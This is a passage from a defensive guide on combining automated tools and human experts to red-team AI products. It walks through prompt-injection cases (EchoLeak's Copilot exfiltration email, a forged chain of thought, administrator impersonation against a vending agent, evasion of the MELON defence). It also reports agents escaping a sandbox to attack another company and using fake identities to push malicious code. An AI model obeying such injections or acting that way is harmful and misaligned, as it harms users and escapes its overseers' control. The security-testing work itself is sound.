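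The researchers went through that list and found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation from the attacker. They then found a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address with no invitation. They also included an instruction in the email telling its "recipient" not to mention it, so Copilot's answer wouldn't reveal the source. To make Copilot pick up the email more often, they made it long, with many sections, each presented as a guide to a common office subject.

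The evidence that people did this is good but incomplete. Ravia writes as "we" throughout, reports the dead ends and calls part of the search tedious. The team did use software in one experiment, to test their suspicion that odd spellings could scatter copies of the email widely enough for Copilot's search to find one of them whatever the question. The idea worked on an OpenAI program that turns text into numbers for comparing meaning, but they didn't know which program Copilot used, and they settled for the long email. Ravia mentions no automated attacker but doesn't rule one out.

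Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed prompt injection for years, called the Copilot attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Its basic pattern, in which a planted instruction hides private data in a link, was old. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) lists the defences Microsoft had in place: the classifier, the filter on Copilot's output and the browser's list of approved addresses. The attack was new in getting past all of them at once. Each gap would look minor in a bug report. A filter that misses an unusual link style is a formatting slip, and a Teams service that fetches web addresses is presumably working as intended. Together, the gaps exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history.

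Someone also had to realize that the attack was possible. Copilot's makers had restricted it to employees, so a tester who accepted that limit would have attacked it as an employee. The EchoLeak researchers instead treated anyone who could email the company as a user of Copilot.

### What automated attackers have found

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attack that a program found against the company's own browser agent. The program puts a hostile email into a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and instead sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

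The attacking program was a language model that OpenAI had trained for the purpose. Before settling on an attack, it could send a draft to a simulator, see all of the browser agent's reasoning and actions in response, and try again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning. OpenAI reports that the program found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. This is one of the clearest claims on record that a program invented something, but it is hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't describe the strategies or say how much human testing had failed to find them. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the program or a member of staff chose resignation as the goal.

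GPT-Red's "fake chain of thought" is better documented. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and they treat that reasoning as reliable. In Wallace and colleagues' example, GPT-Red controls a search result that the target will read. It fills the result with plausible content, followed by text in the style of the target's own notes. The fake notes cite a policy that doesn't exist and conclude that it requires running a certain command. The target treats the notes as its own and runs the command, which sends out simulated private data. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the developers, compared this to telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they have already verified it, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*.

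People chose the situation, the goal and the place where GPT-Red could write, but GPT-Red itself discovered that the target model would readily mistake a good imitation of its reasoning for the real thing. The training record supports this, since GPT-Red sent crude orders to ignore previous instructions early in training and began imitating reasoning only later, while the defenders were learning to resist simpler attacks. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, but that three outside researchers, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, also discovered it in work published in 2026. This evidence suggests that a program can invent a type of attack at about the same time as specialists do, which goes well beyond what anyone had shown a year earlier.

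GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent developed by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy chats with customers, tracks stock, sets prices and orders goods. GPT-Red got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding invented details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

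This is close to what a dishonest customer of the invented shop would want, and GPT-Red did it to a live product. But OpenAI had given it a description of the system, all three goals and a simulated copy to practise on. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red could see which tools the agent called in the simulation. Posing as an administrator is a very old trick, and GPT-Red's contribution was to find a version that worked, which it did by testing many messages in the simulation. Giving it only the description and an instruction to cost the owner money would have better tested whether it can work out for itself which attacks on a vending machine are worthwhile.

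The search program that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 got even more direction. Its instructions, which a person had edited, named the goal and the exact tool calls that the target should make. The researchers noticed no new strategy among its attacks, but it did find a trick against one defence, MELON, without anyone suggesting it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to an injected instruction. Without any information about how MELON works, the program beat it on 76% of cases with one target model. When the researchers gave the program a full description of the defence, it quickly produced text that triggers the attack only when the agent isn't summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

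### Who did each step

In the table below, "people" means that the account credits people and mentions no program at that step, though one may have been used. The Microsoft cases date from 2024 or earlier.

| Finding | Choosing the goal | Noticing the weak point | Inventing the attack | Refining it | Joining it to other flaws | Recognising the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old video component | People | Probably a program | Known type | Not stated | Not stated | People |
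| Biased image generator | People | People | People | Not needed | Not needed | People |
| Distressed user | People | People | People | People | Not needed | People, with specialists |
| Visual synonyms (2022) | People | People | People | Not stated | Not needed | People |
| Imitated voice (2024) | No goal; people chose the area | People | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | People |
| EchoLeak (2025) | People | People | People | People | People | People |
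| Resignation letter (2025) | Not stated | Program | Program | Program | None reported | Not stated |
| Fake chain of thought (2026) | People | Program, where people let it write | Program | Program | None reported | People, by defining success |
| Vending machine (2026) | People | Program, from people's description | Program, with an old trick | Program | None reported | People, by defining success |

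Programs have most clearly taken over the step of refining attacks. GPT-Red even learned to extract a secret PIN by asking questions that narrowed down the possibilities. Dylan Hunn, who helped create it, said its advantage over a human tester is that it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the replica of the arena, an ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack per scenario without trying it out did about as well as the human contestants, and it did much better once it could test its attacks on the target and revise them. Repetition alone doesn't explain that kind of gain. In a separate experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker did better when it could learn from each reply than when it used the same number of queries as independent tries.

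Programs have a mixed record at inventing attacks, because "creativity" covers several abilities. One is finding words or images that a model misreads, such as the visual synonyms and the fake chain of thought, and programs are now good at this. Another is seeing that an ordinary feature can serve a purpose its makers never intended, as the EchoLeak researchers did with the Teams service. Programs in the published product tests had little opportunity to show this ability, because each had a fixed place to write and a fixed goal. A third is imagining a user whom nobody had listed, such as a grieving person who confides in a chatbot. This takes no technical skill, and in these cases it always came from people.

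Programs could use application context, but people had to collect it. GPT-Red worked from a written description of the vending machine, and the search program worked from one of MELON. Neither had to find out what the owner cared about. At the invented shop, someone would have to give the program the refund rules, the $100 limit and the fact that small refunds are paid before the goods are returned. A capable program with those facts might well spot the five pans. Without them, it would probably look for the customers' addresses, because the training situations and the public lists of attacks have taught it to steal data.

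People chose the goals even in the successes that OpenAI credits to programs, apart from the resignation letter, where the record doesn't show who chose the goal. GPT-Red made a smaller choice in one test, where it decided which of ten data-theft tasks to attack next and applied lessons from one to another, but people had written the tasks. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) describes an exception, in which two OpenAI models broke out of their sealed environment during a hacking test in July 2026 and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative.

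Only the human cases involve combining flaws, partly because of how the tests were set up. GPT-Red was always limited to altering a single tool response or a small set of files in the target's task, which is reasonable because a real attacker seldom controls more. The five refund emails don't fit that setup because they are separate messages, each harmless by itself. EchoLeak would fit only partly. GPT-Red could have written the email, but the route through Teams depended on the browser's rules and on a service outside Copilot.

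A program can detect harm as well as a person can when the harm is a definite event, such as a changed price or a sent email. With other harms, programs make mistakes, and a trained attacker will look for those mistakes. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the target was told never to produce Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The marking program recorded a violation because Chinese characters are Unicode symbols, although no one was harmed. Wallace and colleagues describe such borderline prompts as a common trick of their attackers. When they replayed the arena's human attacks against GPT-5.6, a person checked the only apparent success and found it was a marking error. Nasr and colleagues also needed human judges to settle appeals from contestants whose attacks the automatic check had misjudged.

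GPT-Red also has weaknesses. The Next Web reports that it is poor at long back-and-forth attacks and at hiding instructions in images, and that human testers keep catching things it misses. Wallace and colleagues say, more mildly, that it has had less training on images, attacks over several turns and jailbreaks, and that they plan to train it more on all three. They show an image attack that looks competent, a forged coffee receipt with a fake web address in it, but they publish no scores for images or long conversations, so the size of the weakness is unknown. Microsoft's cases suggest why it matters. The tests with distressed users were long conversations, and in another operation, a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the testers wrote the same sort of request across a picture.

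In another footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red's results don't make it universally better than human testers, who may find situations or types of attack that it didn't explore. Neither they nor The Next Web gives an example. A list of what people found and GPT-Red missed would be more informative than most of the cases above.

### What the public record leaves out

The number of rows in the table that credit people is very weak evidence that people find most serious flaws. Microsoft's testers had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, but they published only five case studies, which they picked to illustrate lessons. One of those lessons is that the human element is crucial, and the case of the distressed user appears under that heading. Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that PyRIT, their attack software, helped them find important flaws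 faster, but they don't credit it with anything in the five cases.

The incentives behind other accounts are similar. A researcher who finds a clever chain of flaws names it, publishes the story and gets the credit. Aim Security also had a product to sell, and Ravia's article recommends the firm's own protective software as the remedy. When a scanner finds that a chatbot gives away its instructions, the result goes into a private report, a programmer fixes the chatbot, and nobody writes an article. The public record therefore lacks routine findings, which are most of what scanners produce. Some of these may be serious, since an old attack can empty a database just as a new one can.

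People also rarely say which tools they used. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers for OpenAI commonly record the prompts and replies, the type of problem, how serious it is, and how they judged that, but they do not list how the tester came up with the prompt. People can write "we discovered" about a finding that began as one line in a program's output. They can also credit the AI in a headline when a person spent a week preparing the simulation, the goals and the description.

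OpenAI spent a great deal of computing power training automated attackers, so it has reason to advertise them. Its posts on the browser agent and GPT-Red describe striking successes but give no comparable account of what the programs failed to find. OpenAI also has good reason to withhold some discoveries because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, publishing a little-known jailbreak could help those who want to misuse a model. Some of the worst findings, by both people and programs, are therefore likely to stay private.

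The dates of the cases may distort the picture more than any of this. Every case in the table that credits people comes from January 2025 or earlier, and every case that credits a program became public in December 2025 or later, so comparing the two groups also means comparing different years. A person thought of visual synonyms in 2022, but that doesn't show that a program couldn't do it now, and given the fake chain of thought, it probably could. In the 2026 cases, people still chose what to attack, described the product and decided what would count as harm, and those steps offer more durable lessons.

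A company that wants to know how this division looks for its own products can keep a better record than any of these. Beside each finding, the tester notes who or what did each of the six steps and which tool was running at the time. The tester has to write this down during the test, because a month later people tend to remember the idea as their own.

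## Dividing the work between tools and experts

Most AI products need both tools and experts, so the planner has to choose between them for each test. Here, a test means one attacker trying to gain one thing, such as a customer trying to get a refund after the 30-day limit. The planner can make most of these choices by answering five questions.

1. Is the goal known in advance? Try to write the test as a sentence that names the attacker, what the attacker controls and what the attacker gains. If nobody can write that sentence, give the job to an expert, who starts by finding out what the sentence should be.
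2. Can a program check success? Payments, changed prices and leaked passwords leave a trace that a program can look for. In 39 of the arena's 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary code to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. If only a person can judge the reply, a tool can still send the attacks.
3. Can the tool reach the flaw through the interface it uses? Many scanners send text and read text. They can't attach a file, write from a second customer's account or look at the payment record unless a programmer connects them to those things.
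4. Must the test run again at each release? A new model, a new tool or a reworded instruction can reopen an old flaw. Repetition favours a program, even for a flaw that a person found, and it makes the programmer's time in the third question easier to justify.
5. How bad would a miss be? If a miss would cost a few hundred dollars, one method will do. If it would expose customers' addresses, use a program and an expert on the same test.

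A program should do the test when the goal is clear, the result can be checked and a program can reach the flaw. If one of these is missing, a person usually needs to supply only that part. For the program, a scanner is enough when a known attack would reveal the flaw, but an automated attacker is better when the product has defences that a fixed list of attacks won't get past.

For the invented shop's assistant, the answers lead to this plan:

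| Test | Who or what does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known injections that ask for the assistant's instructions | Scanner, at every release | The attacks are old, and matching text is enough to recognise success |
| A stranger's email that obtains another customer's address | Automated attacker at every release, plus an expert before launch | A program can look for the address of an invented customer, but a miss would expose real ones |
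| A refund 60 days after delivery | Automated attacker, at every release | The payment record shows whether it worked, and success may take many rewordings |
| More than $100 from one order without approval | Expert first, then a program at every release | Someone has to notice that the limit might apply to each refund separately |
| The lookup tool's access to other customers' orders | A programmer reads the account's permissions, and a program checks them after each change | Nobody needs to attack anything to see that the account can read the whole database |
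| Outdated components in the mail server and attachment code | Conventional security scanner | Public lists describe the flaws, and emails to the model wouldn't reveal them |
| Instructions hidden in a photo of damaged goods | Expert, until a programmer adapts the tool to attach pictures | The shop's tool sends only text |
| Abusive or embarrassing replies | Automated attacker sends the emails, and a person marks the doubtful replies | Programs handle the clear cases and make mistakes on the borderline ones |
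| A customer returning a dead relative's belongings | Expert tester with a customer-service specialist | The shop hasn't decided what a bad reply would be |
| An email that makes the assistant mislead the staff who approve large refunds | Expert | The harm happens when an employee believes the assistant, which the tool can't record |

Once an expert has shown that five refunds of $80 get past the $100 limit, a program can send the same five emails at every release. The shop can also define the attack's goal more broadly, as any order whose refunds total more than $100 without staff approval. A program that reads the payment record could then detect tricks nobody has described, as long as the automated attacker is free to send several emails. Companies often define a failure by what a bad reply looks like, but a tool can find much more if they define it by the loss.

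### How far volume goes

Persistence is the main reason to use a program. Recall that the chance of at least one success in n independent tries, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The lowest attack success rate in the 2025 arena was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5. At that rate, 100 tries give about a 39% chance of at least one success, and 460 tries give about 90%. A person who types one attack every five minutes would need 38 hours to make 460 tries against one scenario. At the arena's highest rate, 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26 tries give a 90% chance and would take the same person about two hours.

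The formula also helps testers interpret a clean result. If n independent tries all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/n. After 100 failures, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 460, about 0.65%. If 1,000 dishonest customers each tried once at a rate of 0.65%, about six or seven would succeed.

Real tries are seldom independent. Suppose that one in ten of a tool's attack ideas works 5% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is again 0.5%. A tool that picks an idea at random for every try has the 39% and 90% chances given above. A tool that picks one idea and keeps repeating it has at most a 10% chance, because nine times in ten its idea doesn't work. It almost reaches 10% within 100 tries, so the other 360 add almost nothing. Most tools fall between these two, since many of their attacks are rewordings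 of one another. A buyer therefore needs to know how many distinct ideas a tool has as well as how many prompts it sends.

Averages over scenarios cause a similar problem. The 0.5% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 includes 24 scenarios in which no contestant succeeded, so it doesn't mean that 460 tries give a 90% chance of breaking any particular scenario. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, which suggests that the crowd as a whole wasn't running out of ideas, whereas a scanner with a fixed list has nothing new to try once it reaches the end.

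Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. An automated attacker that learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on its fiftieth try than on its first, so the formula understates the danger.

A scanner cannot find a flaw outside its set of goals. If it happened to send the five refund emails, it would collect $400 and record five passes. For such a flaw, p in the formula is zero no matter how long the scanner runs.

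### What the tries cost

Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One note that human testing is expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases, and that automation is cheaper. For illustration, an automated attempt might cost $0.05, including the models that write the attack, answer it and mark the reply. An expert might cost $1,500 for an eight-hour day and type 96 attacks in that time, or about $16 per attack.

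Trying each of 20 scenarios 460 times takes 9,200 tries. The program can run them for $460, while an expert would need 96 days to type them, at a cost of about $144,000. It makes little sense to hire an expert for this work. A good expert would also change the plan after the first dozen tries.

Automated testing also takes people's time. An expert might spend two days writing the scenarios and connecting the tool to the product. If the marking program raises a false alarm on 1% of tries, checking the 92 false alarms at five minutes each takes about another day. Those three days would cost $4,500, roughly ten times as much as the tries. Even if the price of a try rose to $0.50, the total would be about $9,000. The price of model use is therefore a poor guide to the cost of automated testing, and a tool that halves the false alarms may be worth more than one that halves the price of a try.

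Five days of an expert's time would cost $7,500 at the same rate and would buy perhaps a few hundred tries. The expert's value lies in pursuing goals that nobody had written down. The trick with the pans costs the shop $400 each time, so 19 customers using it would cost more than the expert. If the expert had only an even chance of finding it, the visit would pay for itself at 38 customers. Skipping the expert might be reasonable for a shop with a few hundred orders a year, but probably not for one with a million.

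Human testing can be inexpensive. The arena offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 271,588 attempts, or about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per successful attack. Those figures exclude the cost of the platform, staff and models, and they depend on most entrants accepting a small chance of a prize as payment. A contest can therefore produce large numbers of attempts as well as a program can, but the organisers still have to choose the goals and expose a copy of the product to strangers.

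### Several techniques on the same software

The best evidence for using more than one method comes from ordinary web software, where researchers have run several techniques on the same application and compared the flaws each one found. *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) did this for OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR, two web applications that hold patients' records. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code.

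Both teams used four techniques. In exploratory testing, people attacked the application without a plan, relying on what they knew. In planned testing, they worked through written test cases. Automated attack tools sent hostile input to the running application, much as a scanner does to an AI product. Source-code tools searched the program's code for patterns that indicate a flaw.

| Flaws found | Exploratory testing | Planned testing | Automated attack tools | Source-code tools |
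|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR (2011) | 12 | 63 | 710 | 1,321 |
| Tolven eCHR (2011) | 0 | 37 | 22 | 50 |
| OpenMRS (2022) | 185 | 37 | 23 | 823 |
| OpenMRS, more severe only | 165 | 32 | 17 | 142 |
| OpenMRS, found by no other technique | 157 | 11 | 13 | 822 |

The techniques found mostly different flaws. Elder and colleagues counted 1,033 different flaws in OpenMRS, of which about 30 (3%) were found by more than one technique. Even the two source-code tools, which found 598 and 235 flaws, had only 10 in common. Austin also found almost no flaws with more than one technique. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, which adds a third medical records system to Austin's two, calls the sets of flaws from different tools "largely orthogonal", meaning that you can predict little about one tool's list from another's.

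Each technique tended to find different kinds of flaws. Austin's planned tests mostly revealed design flaws, such as missing records of who had done what, while the source-code tools found coding mistakes. A report with many findings can still omit a whole category of flaw that nobody tested for. In OpenMRS, all four techniques missed outdated components because Elder and colleagues had left out the tools that look for them.

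About nine in ten of the flaws that exploratory testers found in OpenMRS were severe, compared with fewer than two in ten of those found by the source-code tools. But 100 of the severe flaws they found were cross-site scripting flaws, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in another user's browser, and the testers found them all in a short time. There were also 62 testers, all students, compared with two automated attack tools. The comparison shows what a large group of semi-skilled people can add, and it may overstate what one hired tester would add.

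The two studies differ on which technique is faster. In Austin's study, the automated attack tool found 71 flaws in OpenEMR per hour of human work, while exploratory testing found 0.4. In the OpenMRS study, exploratory testing was the fastest technique, at 2.22 flaws an hour, and the automated attack tools were the slowest, at 0.55.

The way flaws were counted explains part of this. Elder and colleagues merged alerts that pointed to the same flaw, and their attack tools had raised 787 correct alerts for 23 flaws, or about 34 per flaw. They suspect that Austin counted every alert as a flaw, but couldn't confirm it because Austin's counting rules weren't published. If the same ratio held for OpenEMR, the 710 flaws would become about 21, found at about 2 an hour, which is still five times the rate of exploratory testing. Austin's rates also exclude tool setup time. Comparing an AI scanner with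 an expert by number of findings raises the same counting problem, since a hundred prompts that all reveal the assistant's instructions expose one flaw.

False alarms varied just as widely. One of the two attack tools in the OpenMRS study raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. Nearly all the false alerts came from one rule that didn't suit the application, and nobody had adjusted the tool before using it. The other tool's alerts were correct 95% of the time.

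None of the comparisons of AI attackers described earlier is equivalent to the OpenMRS study. Nasr and colleagues came closest, but they supplied every goal, so neither side had the chance to find a flaw outside the list. An equivalent study would give a finished AI product to a scanner, an automated attacker, testers with a plan and testers without one, and then compare the flaws each found. This would be laborious, since the four graduate students on the OpenMRS study put in a combined eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time.

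Until someone does the same for AI products, the web results are the best available argument for combining methods, though only by analogy. An AI product contains plenty of ordinary software, and the results apply directly to that software but not to the model. Source-code tools found most of the flaws in two of the three applications above, but no comparable tool can examine a model's weights and detect that the model will treat a forged administrator message as genuine. Testers have to look for flaws in the model by attacking the running system.

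Research on ordinary software also gives some support for running automated analysis before manual testing. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Clark describes teams that did just enough work to start automated analysis on many targets before assigning people to any one of them, and reports evidence that this made the teams more effective.

### What practitioners say

Interviews show that companies now often divide the work badly. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The first two interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 made up the main study. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. The participants included testers inside technology companies, contractors, university researchers and a specialist in risk and crisis management. More than half had less than a year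 of red-teaming experience.

Of the 15 participants in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate, poor performers or a bad match for their needs. One, who worked for a social media company, said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. The group was small and mostly inexperienced, and the tools they described existed before the end of 2025. Their opinions are good evidence that they were dissatisfied, but nobody measured what the tools could find, so the opinions are weak evidence of that.

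One participant used a general chatbot to do what the specialised tools didn't. The tester needed to flood a system with false information but had few convincing examples, so they collected some from the web and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions. The whole team then adopted the method. Answering the five questions would lead to the same division of work, with a person choosing the goal and a program producing the examples in bulk.

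Elsewhere, people did work suited to a scanner. The social media tester's team of four divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed little else. The risk specialist, brought in to test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A scanner could have covered that list, because the goal was known, a program could check whether it was met, and the chatbot took ordinary text. The specialist would then have been free to think about risks that weren't on the list.

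Participants valued experts from outside computing, but with reservations. One wanted specialists in many fields to write the first examples and principles for an automated tool to learn from, since a tool has nothing to start from in a new field. Another worked on a therapy chatbot that psychologists had helped design. The psychologists knew their own field but not how the model worked. The questionnaires they used with patients confused or annoyed people when a chatbot sent them, so the company shortened the questionnaires. Ren and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a field can't replace knowledge of the users. The shop's customer-service specialist knows how to answer a bereaved customer by phone, but the test should also include people who have had to write such an email.

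A company can also waste expert time by how it treats its testers. One participant's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win. Another said that managers ordered a halt to attacks that had exposed a flaw in the system's basic design. One participant also said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for flaws along the same lines and became less creative. A company that assigns the hardest tests to its own staff should therefore protect them from pressure and bring in at least one tester who hasn't seen the defences.

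Another reason to automate is the strain that participants described from repeatedly labelling violent and pornographic material, usually without professional support. Programs can do much of that labelling, although one participant pointed out that people have to label the examples used to train the programs.

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five industry developers who build applications on language models, including banking chatbots. Their tests depended on the application. Some clients, for example, didn't want a chatbot to mention competitors' products, which no general scanner would check for. Teams that lacked expertise in harmful or sensitive requests sometimes hired outside firms. Unexpected failures kept appearing once people used the products, and the developers used them to revise the next version. Lee and Kahng add that red teamers' findings rarely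 become part of a lasting set of tests. If that is common, companies are paying experts to find flaws but skipping the cheap next step of having a program check for them from then on.

Surveys of the wider security industry have had similar results, though they cover security testing in general, not only tests of AI products. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reported on a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems). The share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing had fallen by 20 percentage points, to 9%. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*, reported that more than three-quarters of respondents said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. Cobalt benefits if buyers conclude that they still need human testers.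 A fall in sole reliance is also not necessarily a fall in trust, because a company can think highly of a tool and still not want to rely on it alone.

### If models learn the context too

The plan for the shop assumes that people will work out what the product is for and who could profit from abusing it, but stronger models may take over that work too. It mostly involves reading the refund rules, code and permissions and looking for a way to make money, and there is no obvious reason why a capable model couldn't do that. Purpura and colleagues single out RedAgent, a 2024 system, for writing attacks tailored to the agent it targets. They also list several automated methods for long conversations, which appeared after a study in which people did much better than automated attacks in such conversations.

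Peapell (2026), in *Human-led, AI-assisted testing*, gives the usual division, that AI finds vulnerabilities and humans understand risk, under a headline that says AI won't replace penetration testers "yet". Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports research by CREST, a membership body for security-testing firms, on tests that imitate a particular real attacker's methods. Among the firms that provide these tests, 81% use AI beyond the experimental stage, but with limited autonomy. Firms may limit its autonomy as much out of caution as because of its ability, since such tests often run on live systems, where a mistake could interrupt business.

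The opposing view is probably right about anything the company has written down, such as the shop's $100 limit and its policy of paying small refunds early. A model is less likely to account for facts that nobody has recorded, such as a warehouse that stops checking returned parcels in December. The staff could supply those facts, but only if someone let the model question them and they answered honestly.

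Deciding which losses matter depends more on authority than on skill. A model can list twenty ways to cheat a shop and estimate the cost of each. The owner still has to decide which losses are acceptable, and may prefer losing some money on refunds to making honest customers wait.

The five questions will still apply if models improve, but some of the answers will change. A company can check this at little expense by giving a model the documents its expert would read and asking for a list of goals before the expert starts. If the list contains most of what the expert later proposes, the company will need fewer expert days for finding goals in the next round, and it can use the days saved on the tests where missing a problem would do the most harm.

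## Running a combined test from scan to retest

Besides assigning each test to a program or an expert, a plan must also specify the order of the work and what each passes to the other. In the example below, the invented shop assigns its programmer and customer-service manager to the test and hires a testing firm, which sends an analyst to run the tools and two experts for five days each. All the shop's numbers are illustrative.

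| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and harms | The assistant's purpose, the refund rules, past complaints | A list of attackers and losses, and limits on the testing | Owner |
| Map the product | Code, instructions, permissions | Every way in, every tool, and a numbered version to test | Programmer, with one expert |
| Run the broad scan | The map, the list of losses, a stock of attacks | A log of emails, replies and tool calls, with alarms | Analyst |
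| Sort and confirm | Alarms and logs | Confirmed flaws, with steps to reproduce them | Analyst, with an expert checking a sample |
| Test by hand | The map at first, the scan's results later | More flaws, and attacks worth varying | Experts |
| Make variants | One working attack and a note of what may change | The conditions under which the attack works | The expert who found it |
| Fix | The cause of each flaw | A new numbered version and a list of accepted risks | Programmer for the method, owner for the priorities |
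| Retest | Every attack so far | A result for each flaw, and tests for later releases | Owner |

### Agreeing the scope and the harms

The owner and the customer-service manager start by writing down who might attack the assistant and what each attacker would gain. Copying the harms from the scanner's menu wouldn't cover the shop's own rules. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the guide to a hosted scanner that uses PyRIT, lists harms such as hateful content, sexual content and leaks of sensitive data. It also lists prohibited actions, but that category tests policies that the user supplies. The shop would still have to write down that nobody should get back more than $100 on an order without approval.

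The list of harms also helps decide whom to hire. If a tenth of the shop's customers write in Polish, one of the testers should read Polish. Even Microsoft's in-house team needs outside help, and in July 2026 the company announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that finding many of the riskiest failures takes knowledge of a language, region or specialist subject that no single internal team can fully supply.

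Through EXTRA, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents for independent research. The gifts have no conditions attached, so the labs don't have to test products. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's research, according to Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*. Microsoft is also building a network of outside specialists who can join its red teaming when a test needs them. Other companies could copy the network on a small scale, although the announcement includes no findings on how well it works.

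The scope has to limit the programs as well as the people. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent used fake identities to press a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI had given the agents open internet access without telling them not to deceive people, and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live.

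The shop therefore enforces its limits in software. The automated attacker works on a copy of the assistant, with invented customers, a mail server that delivers only to test inboxes and a payment link that moves no money. The attacker has no other internet access, and the analyst gets an alert if it tries to reach anything else.

### Mapping the product

The programmer lists every way text can reach the model, every tool the model can call, and what each tool's account can read or change. An expert checks this list against the running assistant, because documents tend to describe the product as planned. At the shop, the programmer has listed emails and attachments but forgotten the delivery notes that customers type at checkout. The lookup tool returns those notes with the order, so a stranger can use them to get text to the model.

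The programmer also has to record what the assistant does, because it might claim to have paid a refund without calling the refund tool, or pay one without mentioning it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, evaluated PyRIT for testing agents. Its *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) warns that PyRIT scores what an agent says but doesn't by itself observe the agent's tool calls, and recommends recording the real calls and comparing them with the replies. The shop's programmer makes the test copy log every refund, lookup and outgoing email.

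Once the map exists, the analyst can mark what the scanner doesn't cover and list those gaps for the experts. Microsoft's hosted scanner handles only text, and its test for leaks of sensitive data covers only single messages in English, so it would miss a leak that takes three emails in Polish.

Last, the programmer freezes a version for everyone to test and gives it a number, which has to cover the instructions, permissions and filters as well as the model. Since the shop rents its model, it should ask the developer for a fixed version, or at least record the date of every run. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that, for OpenAI's own models, testing an early version without safeguards can reveal the risks of new abilities but not gaps in the planned safeguards.

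In a combined test, the scan and the experts can end up testing different versions of the product without anyone noticing. Suppose the scan runs on Monday and a programmer tightens the product's instructions on Wednesday. On Thursday an expert can't reproduce a flaw the scan found and calls it a false alarm. The flaw is still there, and it may reappear as soon as somebody rewrites the instructions.

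### Running the broad scan

Microsoft's AI Red Team has used PyRIT alongside manual work on many kinds of target. The team's first 80 or so operations covered about 100 products, of which 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes one operation in detail, the testing of the Phi-3 models before Microsoft released them for anyone to download.

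The team spent six weeks preparing material and testing candidate models. It wrote hundreds of prompts in 15 categories of harm, some paired with images, and used PyRIT to generate variations. For the text models, the testers imagined two attackers. The low-skilled one asked for harmful content in plain English, over one or several turns, and PyRIT ran all of these conversations. The more capable one disguised single requests with encodings, translated them into languages with little training text, or used published jailbreaks. PyRIT ran these too, but people carried out this attacker's longer conversations by hand, including some that escalated gradually.

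A language model scored the replies to the single requests, with separate instructions for each category of harm. Microsoft's developers then trained the Phi-3 models further, the testers attacked again, and the cycle repeated. Harmful replies became less common in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that their percentages of harmful replies are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the testers wrote the prompts to provoke such replies.

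Microsoft (2024) reported a much shorter time when it released PyRIT to the public. In one exercise on a Copilot assistant, testers picked a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. Both accounts can be right, since the hours cover only sending the prompts and scoring the replies in one category. People still had to choose the categories, write the first prompts and wait for fixes, so a buyer should ask which steps a quoted time covers.

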